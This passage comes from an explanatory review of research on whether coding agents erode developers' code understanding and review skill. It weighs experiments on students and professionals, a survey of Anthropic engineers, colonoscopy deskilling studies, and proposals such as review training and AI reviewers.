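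These preferences make sense for an assignment that rewarded only a working game. We can't infer from them what the same students would choose if they had to maintain the game for a year.

### Experiments that compared AI with no AI

*More Code, Less Understanding?*, by Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues, provides the comparison missing from the web game experiment. The 69 participants were students, researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes for each. Half did the AI task first. OpenAI's o1 model then generated technical questions about the code each person had just produced.

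With AI, the median participant completed more than twice as much of the task but answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% without AI. The true loss may be larger, because the questions could not measure knowledge beyond a perfect score. However, participants with AI had usually produced more code, so there was more to ask them about.

The experiment by Bergh and Vassar at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) gave students 30 minutes to write C programs, using either ChatGPT running GPT-4.5 or Google with its AI features switched off. In October 2026, *AI-coding tools could be breaking the junior engineer pipeline* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that students with AI scored higher but "retained far less knowledge". Those with ChatGPT recalled 12 or 13 percentage points less, both immediately and 48 hours later.

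The ChatGPT group had taken in less to begin with, so "retained less" is a slightly misleading description because it suggests that they forgot faster. The published figures are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about 3 to 21 percentage points on the immediate test.

For one question, students had to write down any line of their own code from memory. Right after the session, 85% of the web search group did this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. Two days later, 41% of the ChatGPT group could not recall even part of a line, compared with 4% of the web search group.

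The ChatGPT group also spent less time with the material, about 16 minutes compared with 24, and three of them finished the hardest task in under a minute. It is impossible to tell whether they remembered less because they left the thinking to ChatGPT or because they finished sooner, and in practice the two usually go together.

Of the 29 students in the ChatGPT group, 15 pasted in the instructions or starter code and accepted the answer. The other 14 wrote the code themselves and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. Bergh and Vassar noticed this split during the experiment but do not report recall separately for each subgroup. If the students who wrote their own code remembered as much as the web search group, the loss in recall would come from delegating the work rather than from having access to AI.

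### Experiments that found little or no loss

In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) tested students' understanding of existing code. Fifteen graduate students each added two features to a sports web application of about 3,800 lines, one without AI and one with GitHub Copilot. They had up to 30 minutes for each feature, then answered eight questions about the application, such as which function to inspect for a given bug. The study extended the design of *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025), in which ten undergraduates worked faster with Copilot but worried about not understanding its suggestions.

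Copilot halved the time for the first part of the feature, and the average number of automated tests passed rose from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. Comprehension scores hardly changed, at 7.86 out of 15 without Copilot and 7.27 with it (p = 0.59).

This result does not show that Copilot was harmless, because every student worked without it first. Before using it, they had already spent half an hour in the same application and taken a similar test. Qiao and colleagues point out that this practice should have raised the later scores. Since they did not rise, Copilot may have cancelled out the gain from practice, although the students may also have been getting tired.

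Each student served as their own comparison, which makes the small sample of 15 less of a weakness. But if students' two scores had a correlation of about 0.5, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 15 percentage points to a gain of 7, which includes a loss as large as the one at UNSW.

While working with Copilot, the eight students with the highest scores for understanding switched from writing or inserting code to looking at code 10.8 times on average, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. They spent 8% of their time reading Copilot's responses, while the others spent 24%. Checking code may build understanding, or people who understand a program may find it easier to check. One student who passed all 13 tests by pasting Copilot's first solution scored only 5 out of 15 for understanding.

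In *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding*, Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked 21 students to add user registration to an online shop with about 250 files. One group could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and the other could only search the web. Both groups then added a login function without AI or web access. The second task was similar enough for students to apply what they had learned from the first, but they couldn't just copy the earlier code. After each task, the students sketched how the parts of the system fitted together and answered questions about its details.

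Oertel and colleagues summarise the result as no major difference in comprehension between the groups. Alakmeh and colleagues argue that people differed in ways the averages don't show, and they describe three types of developer. The first type understood, planned and made their changes themselves. The second understood and planned the change but relied on AI to carry it out. The third did well with AI, then struggled without it and understood little. They may well be right, but they developed the types partly from the students' performance and questionnaires, so some of the differences in comprehension between the types probably come from how the types were defined.

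The oldest of these experiments, by Kazemitabaar, Chow and colleagues in 2023, involved 69 young learners and an early AI code generator. This is the Python experiment that Bergh and Vassar cite as finding no significant effect on retention. (*(Im)Paired Programming* cites the same experiment as evidence that AI harms learning, which this result doesn't support.)

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | People | Comparison | What the test covered | Delay | Loss of understanding |
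|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *(Im)Paired Programming* | 54 | Agent or restricted chatbot | Own program | None | Large |
| Martin-Lopez and colleagues | 69 | Any AI tools or none | Own program | None | Moderate |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 | ChatGPT or web search | Own programs and general concepts | None and 48 hours | Moderate |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 | Copilot or no AI | Existing application | None | None detected |
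| Alakmeh and colleagues | 21 | ChatGPT or web search | Architecture and details of the changed system | None, with a second task unaided | No major difference |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 | Code generator or no AI | Introductory Python | None and one week | None detected |

Sample size probably explains part of the disagreement. The gap at UNSW was about 0.7 standard deviations. With 21 people split into two groups, Alakmeh and colleagues would have had only about a one in three chance of detecting a gap of that size. The two results could easily come from the same true effect.

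The results probably also depend on what the tests covered. The three experiments that found a loss asked mainly about code that participants had just produced. People who write such code by hand get to know it almost automatically, while people who delegate it have to read it deliberately. Qiao and colleagues asked about an application that someone else had written. Copilot users and non-users both had to learn it by reading, so writing the new feature by hand gave less of an advantage. In the online shop, too, everyone had to find their way around a large existing system.

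A reviewer needs to understand both the new code and the existing system, because a change can be wrong in itself or conflict with the code around it. The evidence that using a coding agent reduces understanding is stronger for the new code, but neither experiment on an existing system was precise enough to rule out a loss there.

The tools also left people with different amounts to do. Only *(Im)Paired Programming* set out to test an agent that makes the edits itself, and it used GPT-4.1, which is well behind the models that agents use now. A better agent needs fewer corrections, so its user has fewer reasons to read the code, but it might also write clearer code. Students in the agent group whose JavaScript was shorter and had fewer comments understood it better, though questions about simpler code are also easier to answer.

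The longest delay in any of these experiments was a week, and nobody in that experiment used an agent. Developers often return to a program after months, when even the person who wrote it by hand has forgotten much of it. By then, the difference between how well developers understand code they wrote and code they delegated may be much smaller.

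## The argument that developers trained with agents will not learn to review

The experiments on learning and understanding each covered a few hours' work at most, but many developers worry about whole careers. *ai / code review*, a blog post by someone whose team has agents write most of its code, asks "where does the skill to review come from?" if people only review. Matteo Collina, who helps maintain the JavaScript platform Node.js, writes on his blog, Adventures in Nodeland, that "you can't understand what you haven't done yourself." He reviews every change that AI writes for him, and he learned to do so by writing code for years and seeing it break.

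Applied to beginners, the worry amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Reviewing code well depends on being able to read and debug it.
2. People acquire these abilities largely by writing and repairing code.
3. Coding agents remove much of this practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four are true, we should expect developers who trained with agents to review worse than their predecessors did. To conclude that they will never learn, we would also have to show that writing and repairing code is practically the only way to learn, and that agents remove nearly all of that work.

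### What review depends on

Reviewers need to be able to read code. Zi's beginners often could not work out what a short function would return, and someone who can't do that has to judge code by how it looks or by running it. In *Don't Outsource the Learning*, the software engineer Osmani argues that the only defence against a plausible wrong answer is "enough expertise to spot it".

But a reviewer can sometimes find an error without fully understanding the code. Ten of Zi's students could say exactly where a function departed from its description but could not predict its output. Reading well is also not enough, since a missing `await` looks fine to anyone who doesn't know when it is required.

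The connection between debugging and code review is less certain. Debugging starts from a known failure, as it did for Pădurean's students, whereas a reviewer has to suspect a problem before looking for one. But debugging probably teaches people which mistakes to expect, and the gap in the Trio trial was widest on debugging questions. Neither experiment tested whether better debuggers are also better reviewers.

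### Whether writing code teaches people to review it

Computing-education researchers have long compared students' ability to trace, explain and write code. This fragment shows the difference:

```python
ok = True
for i in range(len(a) - 1):
    if a[i] > a[i + 1]:
        ok = False
```

Tracing means working out that `ok` ends up false if the list `a` is 1, 4, 3. Explaining means saying that the code checks whether the list is in ascending order. Writing means producing the code from that description. A reviewer also has to compare the code with what it is supposed to do. If the list must not contain repeats, the code is wrong, because it accepts 2, 2.

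In *Relationships between Reading, Tracing and Writing Skills in Introductory Programming*, Lopez, Whalley and colleagues (2008) analysed the exam answers of students who had taken one semester of programming. Students who were better at tracing and explaining code tended to be better at writing it. Together, these two skills accounted for about 46% of the variance in writing marks (a correlation of about 0.68). Lister, Fidge and Teague later replicated the study with students at another university who had learned Python, and got consistent results. Students who wrote code reasonably well could usually also trace and explain it.

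This correlation doesn't show which skill produces which. Practice at writing may teach people to read, or people may need to read before they can write. Or students who are more able or work harder may be better at both. Lopez and colleagues chose to treat writing as the outcome in their statistical model, but one exam can't show the order in which students acquired the skills.

They suggested a hierarchy in which tracing and explaining code come below writing it. If that is right, beginners can learn a good deal about reading code before they write much, contrary to what Collina's claim implies. But the students were in their first semester and the programs were short, so the hierarchy doesn't show that people can become expert reviewers by reading alone.

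There are other reasons to think that Collina's claim is too strong. In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, people with experience writing assertions were not detectably better at judging them. Years of writing code probably don't reliably make people good reviewers either. In *Read Less, Steer More*, ezyang (2026) found it hard to answer junior developers working with agents who asked how to get better at reading code. He notes that moving from mostly writing code to mostly reviewing it was difficult before AI, and that there was already a shortage of reviewers, though some of that shortage may come from a lack of time or interest.

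Some senior engineers describe learning by doing, and others by reading code. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) interviewed ten engineers with at least five years of experience and ten with a year or less. One senior engineer said that people learn not to take down a live database by doing it once. Another, a staff engineer with 13 years of experience, said he built his mental map of how the pieces of a system connect by reading a lot of code, including other people's.

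These accounts are weak evidence that developers need to write a lot of code to learn to review it. Everyone who became senior before AI wrote a great deal of code because the job required it, so they can't compare themselves with colleagues who read as much code but wrote little.

### How much practice agents remove

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025). Respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. Debugging was the most common daily use, reported by 55%, so people were using Claude to fix code as well as write it.

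Records of Claude Code use at the company show the same trend. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions the agent took without human input rose from an average of 9.8 to 21.2, and the number of human messages per session fell by a third. Models have become more capable since then, so people at the company probably do even less by hand now.

Respondents estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done without it, so that share would not otherwise have given them practice. Many also stayed closely involved, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about Claude may have been more likely to answer.

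Some staff described losing the learning that used to happen by accident. One engineer said that people who debug a hard problem alone read documentation and code that turn out not to matter, but in doing so they are "building a model of how the system works". This happens much less with the agent, the engineer said, because "Claude can just get you to the problem right away." A reviewer needs that kind of model to notice that a change conflicts with code elsewhere.

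Feng and colleagues observed ten junior engineers as each spent up to 30 minutes debugging an unfamiliar web application with the agent in Cursor. The application used React, a library for building web pages, and contained three bugs that produced no error messages. In one, code that ran after React drew the page made React draw it again, causing an endless loop.

Five of the ten participants fixed all three bugs, three fixed two of them, one fixed one, and one fixed none. Afterwards, half rated their understanding of the codebase at 2 out of 5, and nobody chose 5. The fastest participant stopped after seven minutes with two bugs fixed and said that "Cursor did the work". This person also said they usually go on Instagram while an agent is running.

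The participant who fixed nothing had mostly asked the AI conceptual questions instead of letting it make changes. This junior developer also avoided agents at work in order to learn: "I might be faster this time but I might not be faster next time." Avoiding agents may be a sensible choice over a career, but a manager who saw only the results of this half-hour task would have preferred the participant who was on Instagram.

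Juniors are not entirely free to make that choice, because 16 of the 20 engineers in the study said their companies encouraged them to use AI. Some still found ways to learn while using it. One had the agent fix all three bugs, then asked it how the fixes worked and took notes. Two others said they spent the time they saved at work talking to colleagues about design.

Agents therefore do remove practice at writing and repairing code, but how much depends on the person and the employer. None of the juniors had more than a year of professional experience, and the seniors did not do the debugging task, so the study can't show whether agents had slowed anyone's development. The staff engineer with 13 years of experience thought they had. He complained that "junior engineers just have no intuition" and that they reported problems to him without any theory of the cause. Senior engineers may well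 have said the same about beginners before AI, and he had no record of earlier juniors for comparison.

### What could replace the lost practice

In *Agents That Teach*, Mehra, Suri and colleagues (2026) accept that incidental learning will not come back by itself and propose building it into the tools. They use the term "knowledge debt" for the growing gap between what agents have changed and what the developer understands. Their prototype, SHIELD, runs alongside a coding agent and looks for changes that might teach the developer something.

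In their example, a program sends payment notifications and retries any that fail. The agent replaces the fixed waits between attempts with waits that grow after each failure and vary at random. This helps prevent thousands of programs that fail together from retrying together and overloading the server again. SHIELD analyzes the agent's stated reasons for the change, flags the technique as one the developer may not know, and queues a question about it that the developer can answer at any time. If the answer shows a gap, SHIELD offers a short lesson and then another question to check whether the lesson worked.

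Mehra and colleagues have built SHIELD but not yet tested whether anyone learns from it. A busy developer can ignore the queue. SHIELD first estimates what developers know from code they wrote themselves, which works poorly for those who have written very little. Its questions also concern changes that the agent has treated as correct, so they may teach concepts that reviewers need but give no practice in deciding whether a change is wrong. Pădurean's platform comes closer to giving that practice because it plants bugs in the code, although its tests reveal that a bug exists.

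Human teaching is the older alternative. Feng and colleagues suggest that juniors document and justify their most important prompts and that seniors review these along with the code. When five seniors reviewed the juniors' prompts from the debugging task, they gave specific advice. One noticed that a junior kept prompting without reading the results and called this a "prompting spiral".

This would need a lot of senior engineers' time, and one junior said that seniors were already too busy to review code thoroughly. Juniors may also ask seniors for less help. A senior engineer at Anthropic was sad that juniors came to him with questions less often, but he thought they got better answers from Claude and learned faster. If he is right, AI makes up for some of the learning it takes away. The Trio trial gives some reason to doubt this, since people who had an assistant available scored lower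 on average, even though most of them asked it to explain something.

Nobody has yet shown that any of these replacements for the lost practice produces good reviewers, but the claim that nothing can replace it is too strong.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced developers worry about their own skills too. In *Agentic Coding Is a Trap*, Lars Faye urges them to stay alert to "cognitive debt and atrophy". Anthropic's report describes a "paradox of supervision", in which "supervising Claude requires the very coding skills that may atrophy from AI overuse".

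This is a claim about skill decay, the loss of an ability through lack of practice. The argument about beginners concerns skill formation, or acquiring the ability for the first time. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. A developer who has debugged hundreds of programs may remember for years which mistakes to expect, but a beginner has no such experience to remember, so the developer's lasting skill does not show whether a beginner can gain it.

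In The New Atlantis' *Stack Underflow*, a programmer describes taking a simple coding test after more than ten years in the job and giving up almost immediately. They could have described and even taught the solution, but "the muscles of execution had withered". This suggests that the ability to write code without help may fade before the judgment that a reviewer uses. But it is one person's experience, and the test didn't involve reviewing anything.

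Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much it matters if their skills decay. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice. One admitted losing skills but said "those skills could come back if they ever needed to", and another thought coding would never return to how it was. A senior engineer said he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, which he had learned "the hard way", and that he would worry more if he were just starting out. The survey recorded what people believed about their skills and did not test how well anyone reviewed code.

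Lost skills may well come back, but not necessarily in time to help. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) suggests that people regain their skills quickly after a holiday but probably need formal retraining after a year or two away. This is one programmer's rule of thumb, and it describes people who have stopped working altogether, whereas a developer who uses agents still sees code every day.

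### Evidence of decay in colonoscopy

Medicine has better data on how skills decay. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such a system after they had begun to use one.

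They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months afterwards. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the patients in the two periods were equally likely to have adenomas, the doctors missed about a fifth of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. According to The Hospitalist, each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

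The researchers did not assign the two periods at random, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists changes over time, differences between patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

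A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it, and after its removal. Of the 5,013 colonoscopies in the trial, they counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more (a polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma).

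| | Poland, experienced doctors | Norway, experienced doctors | Norway, less experienced doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection rate with AI | Not compared | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Later detection rate without AI | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
| Odds ratio, later compared with before | 0.69 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.53 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 1.12 | 0.79 to 1.34 |

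An odds ratio below 1 means doctors found growths less often afterwards. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the plausible change ranges from a fall of about 5 percentage points to a rise of about 2. The confidence intervals for the two groups of experienced doctors overlap between 0.76 and 0.89, so a moderate loss of skill is compatible with both studies, but a loss as large as the Polish estimate does not fit the Norwegian data.

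The less experienced doctors had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, so their results are relevant to how doctors build skill. They found more polyps while they had AI. Their rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, mainly because doctors who found many polyps did a larger share of the final procedures, but the odds ratio is close to 1. The researchers had expected a lasting improvement in skill, but there was apparently none, and there was no detectable harm either.

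Colonoscopy is an imperfect comparison for code review. The doctors did the same visual search with and without AI, and the system only flagged suspicious areas. A coding agent writes the code and leaves people more to review, so it doesn't reduce their practice at review in the same way. A closer counterpart would be a developer who relies on an AI reviewer to flag suspicious lines and then has to review without it. The studies show that experts can lose skill at a detection task but don't always. Because nobody in either study had trained with AI from the beginning, they provide little evidence about whether a beginner who starts with an agent can learn to review.

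### Learning to review by reviewing

Perhaps people can learn to review by doing it. GitHub argues in *Why developer expertise matters more than ever in the age of AI* that knowing how to review AI-written code is "where real expertise develops". GitHub sells Copilot, so it has an interest in this being true, but the idea is reasonable. Agents produce a lot of code to read, and in the experiment by Braz and colleagues, people who reviewed more often were more likely to find the security flaw.

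A simple calculation shows what the reply assumes. Suppose that an hour of writing or repairing code adds one unit of review skill, and an hour of reviewing adds r units. Someone who writes for W hours and reviews for R hours a week then gains

$$L = W + rR$$

Before agents, a junior might have written for 20 hours a week and reviewed for 4. With r at 0.5, the weekly gain is 22 units. If agents lead the junior to write for 4 hours and review for 20, the gain falls to 14. The junior would still learn to review but would take about 1.6 times as long. If r is greater than 1, the junior would learn faster than before.

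Nobody has measured r, and it may not be a fixed number. Writing may teach some things that no amount of reviewing can, in which case extra hours of review would not make up for less writing practice. Collina's claim that people can't understand what they haven't done is an extreme version of this view. Reviewing may also teach things that writing can't, since it exposes people to solutions they would never have thought of.

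Feedback probably matters most. Code that doesn't work usually fails within minutes of being written, but a defect that a reviewer misses may not appear for months, and someone else may fix it without telling the reviewer. Practice without feedback could just make people faster and more confident. This might be why frequent reviewers in the Chromium OS records missed more security defects, though heavy workloads could also explain it.

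Training could provide the missing feedback. An instructor could mix sound changes with ones that contain planted defects, have trainees accept or reject each change, and then show them the answers. Trainees would learn about both their misses and their false alarms, which ordinary work rarely reveals.

In ordinary work, developers may not even get to practice reviewing. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers, which showed that the number of pull requests merged without review rose by 31.3% as teams moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani attributes this to reviewers being unable to keep up. A junior developer learns nothing about review by approving an agent's work unread, or by having their own work merged unread.

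### Reviewing intent instead of code

Another reply is that the reviewer's job is changing. If people mainly check whether a change does the right thing and fits the design, they may need less of the skill that comes from writing loops and fixing typing errors. In *party of one for code review*, the programmer Beck says he works alone with an AI and can't find anyone to read all its code. He still finds review useful for asking "does this change do what I intended?" and for making sure the structure of the code remains workable.

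Programmers have moved away from such details before. Most no longer manage a computer's memory by hand, and few could review the machine instructions their programs are turned into. Several Anthropic employees compared AI to this earlier change. One advised aspiring engineers to get good at having AI write code and to focus on higher-level concepts.

The comparison depends on how reliable the lower level is. A compiler, which turns code into machine instructions, follows exact rules and almost never gets them wrong. A request in English leaves many details for the agent to decide. In the sports club example, "up to 24 hours before" may turn into code that refuses a cancellation at exactly 24 hours. The reviewer is concerned with intent, but the error is a single character missing from a comparison operator, and to find it someone has to read that line or test that case.

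MPT Solutions, in *agentic coding isnt the trap supervising from your head is*, replies to Faye that teams should rely less on one person's vigilance and more on tests and other written checks. A test for a cancellation at exactly 24 hours would catch the club's error every time, however tired the reviewer is. This is good advice when someone has thought of the case, but the people who write or approve the checks can also miss errors. The programmers Kaufman and Murali studied accepted about half of the wrong assertions they saw.

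The reply also holds only if people can acquire good design judgment without much experience implementing designs. Some of the senior engineers in Feng's study doubted this and said that juniors still have to build their own intuition. But these engineers had learned design and implementation together, so they could not know whether the two can be learned separately. Agents may make design easier to learn, because a beginner can use them to build three versions of a system in a week and see which one breaks.

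### Leaving error detection to AI reviewers

If AI systems can find the errors, people may not need to. According to Osmani, an agent already takes part in more than one in five code reviews on GitHub. The case for relying on AI reviewers doesn't require them to be perfect, because people aren't very good at finding errors either.

Suppose developers catch half of the defective changes they see, and loss of practice reduces this to a quarter. Without an AI reviewer, they would miss 75 of every 100 defective changes instead of 50. If an AI reviewer caught 90 of the 100 and left the other ten to people, they would miss 7.5 instead of 5. The loss of skill would then let through 2.5 more defective changes rather than 25. If AI reviewers are good enough, a less skilled generation of human reviewers could still oversee safer software than the previous generation did.

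This assumes that people would be as good at finding the last ten defects as any others, but they may well be worse. If the agent and the AI reviewer have similar weaknesses, the remaining defects will be ones that take unusual knowledge to find, such as knowledge of an unwritten business rule. Voss applies an older argument by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge to this situation. Bainbridge argued that people have to take over from automation when something abnormal happens, which is when they need the most skill, but that automation has left them with little practice.

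People also have to decide whether an AI reviewer's objections are right. One junior in Feng's study said the AI reviewer at work missed things and raised many false positives about complex designs. Someone who can't tell a real defect from a false alarm may make needless changes or learn to ignore the warnings.

The arrangement may weaken experienced reviewers as well. Loop of Thought's *AI Code Reviews Are Making Senior Engineers Worse* describes seniors who respond to the AI's comments instead of reading the change. The author argues that the obvious errors, which AI now catches, were "the part that trained your intuition". This is plausible, and it is the situation in software most like the one in the colonoscopy studies. But the essay offers no measurements, and the results of those studies conflict.

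### Following developers over years

No published study appears to have followed developers trained with coding agents over several years. Such a study would have been difficult to complete by now, because Claude Code and similar agents became common only around 2025, and most of the juniors in Feng's study had used an agent for a year or less. The longest records of programmers' progress, such as the seven years of Codeforces data, mostly predate agents and measure success in contests rather than in review.

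A long-term study could give new developers a similar review test every year, with both sound and defective changes, and record how much code they write, repair and review in between. It would show whether people who trained with agents improve more slowly and whether they catch up. It could not easily show why, because people who choose to write more code by hand may also be more interested in how it works.

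A shorter experiment could test whether practice at reviewing teaches people to review as quickly as practice at writing code does. Researchers could randomly assign trainees to spend the same number of hours writing code, repairing planted bugs, or reviewing changes and then seeing the answers. All of them would then review the same unfamiliar pull requests. The experiment might take only a few months.
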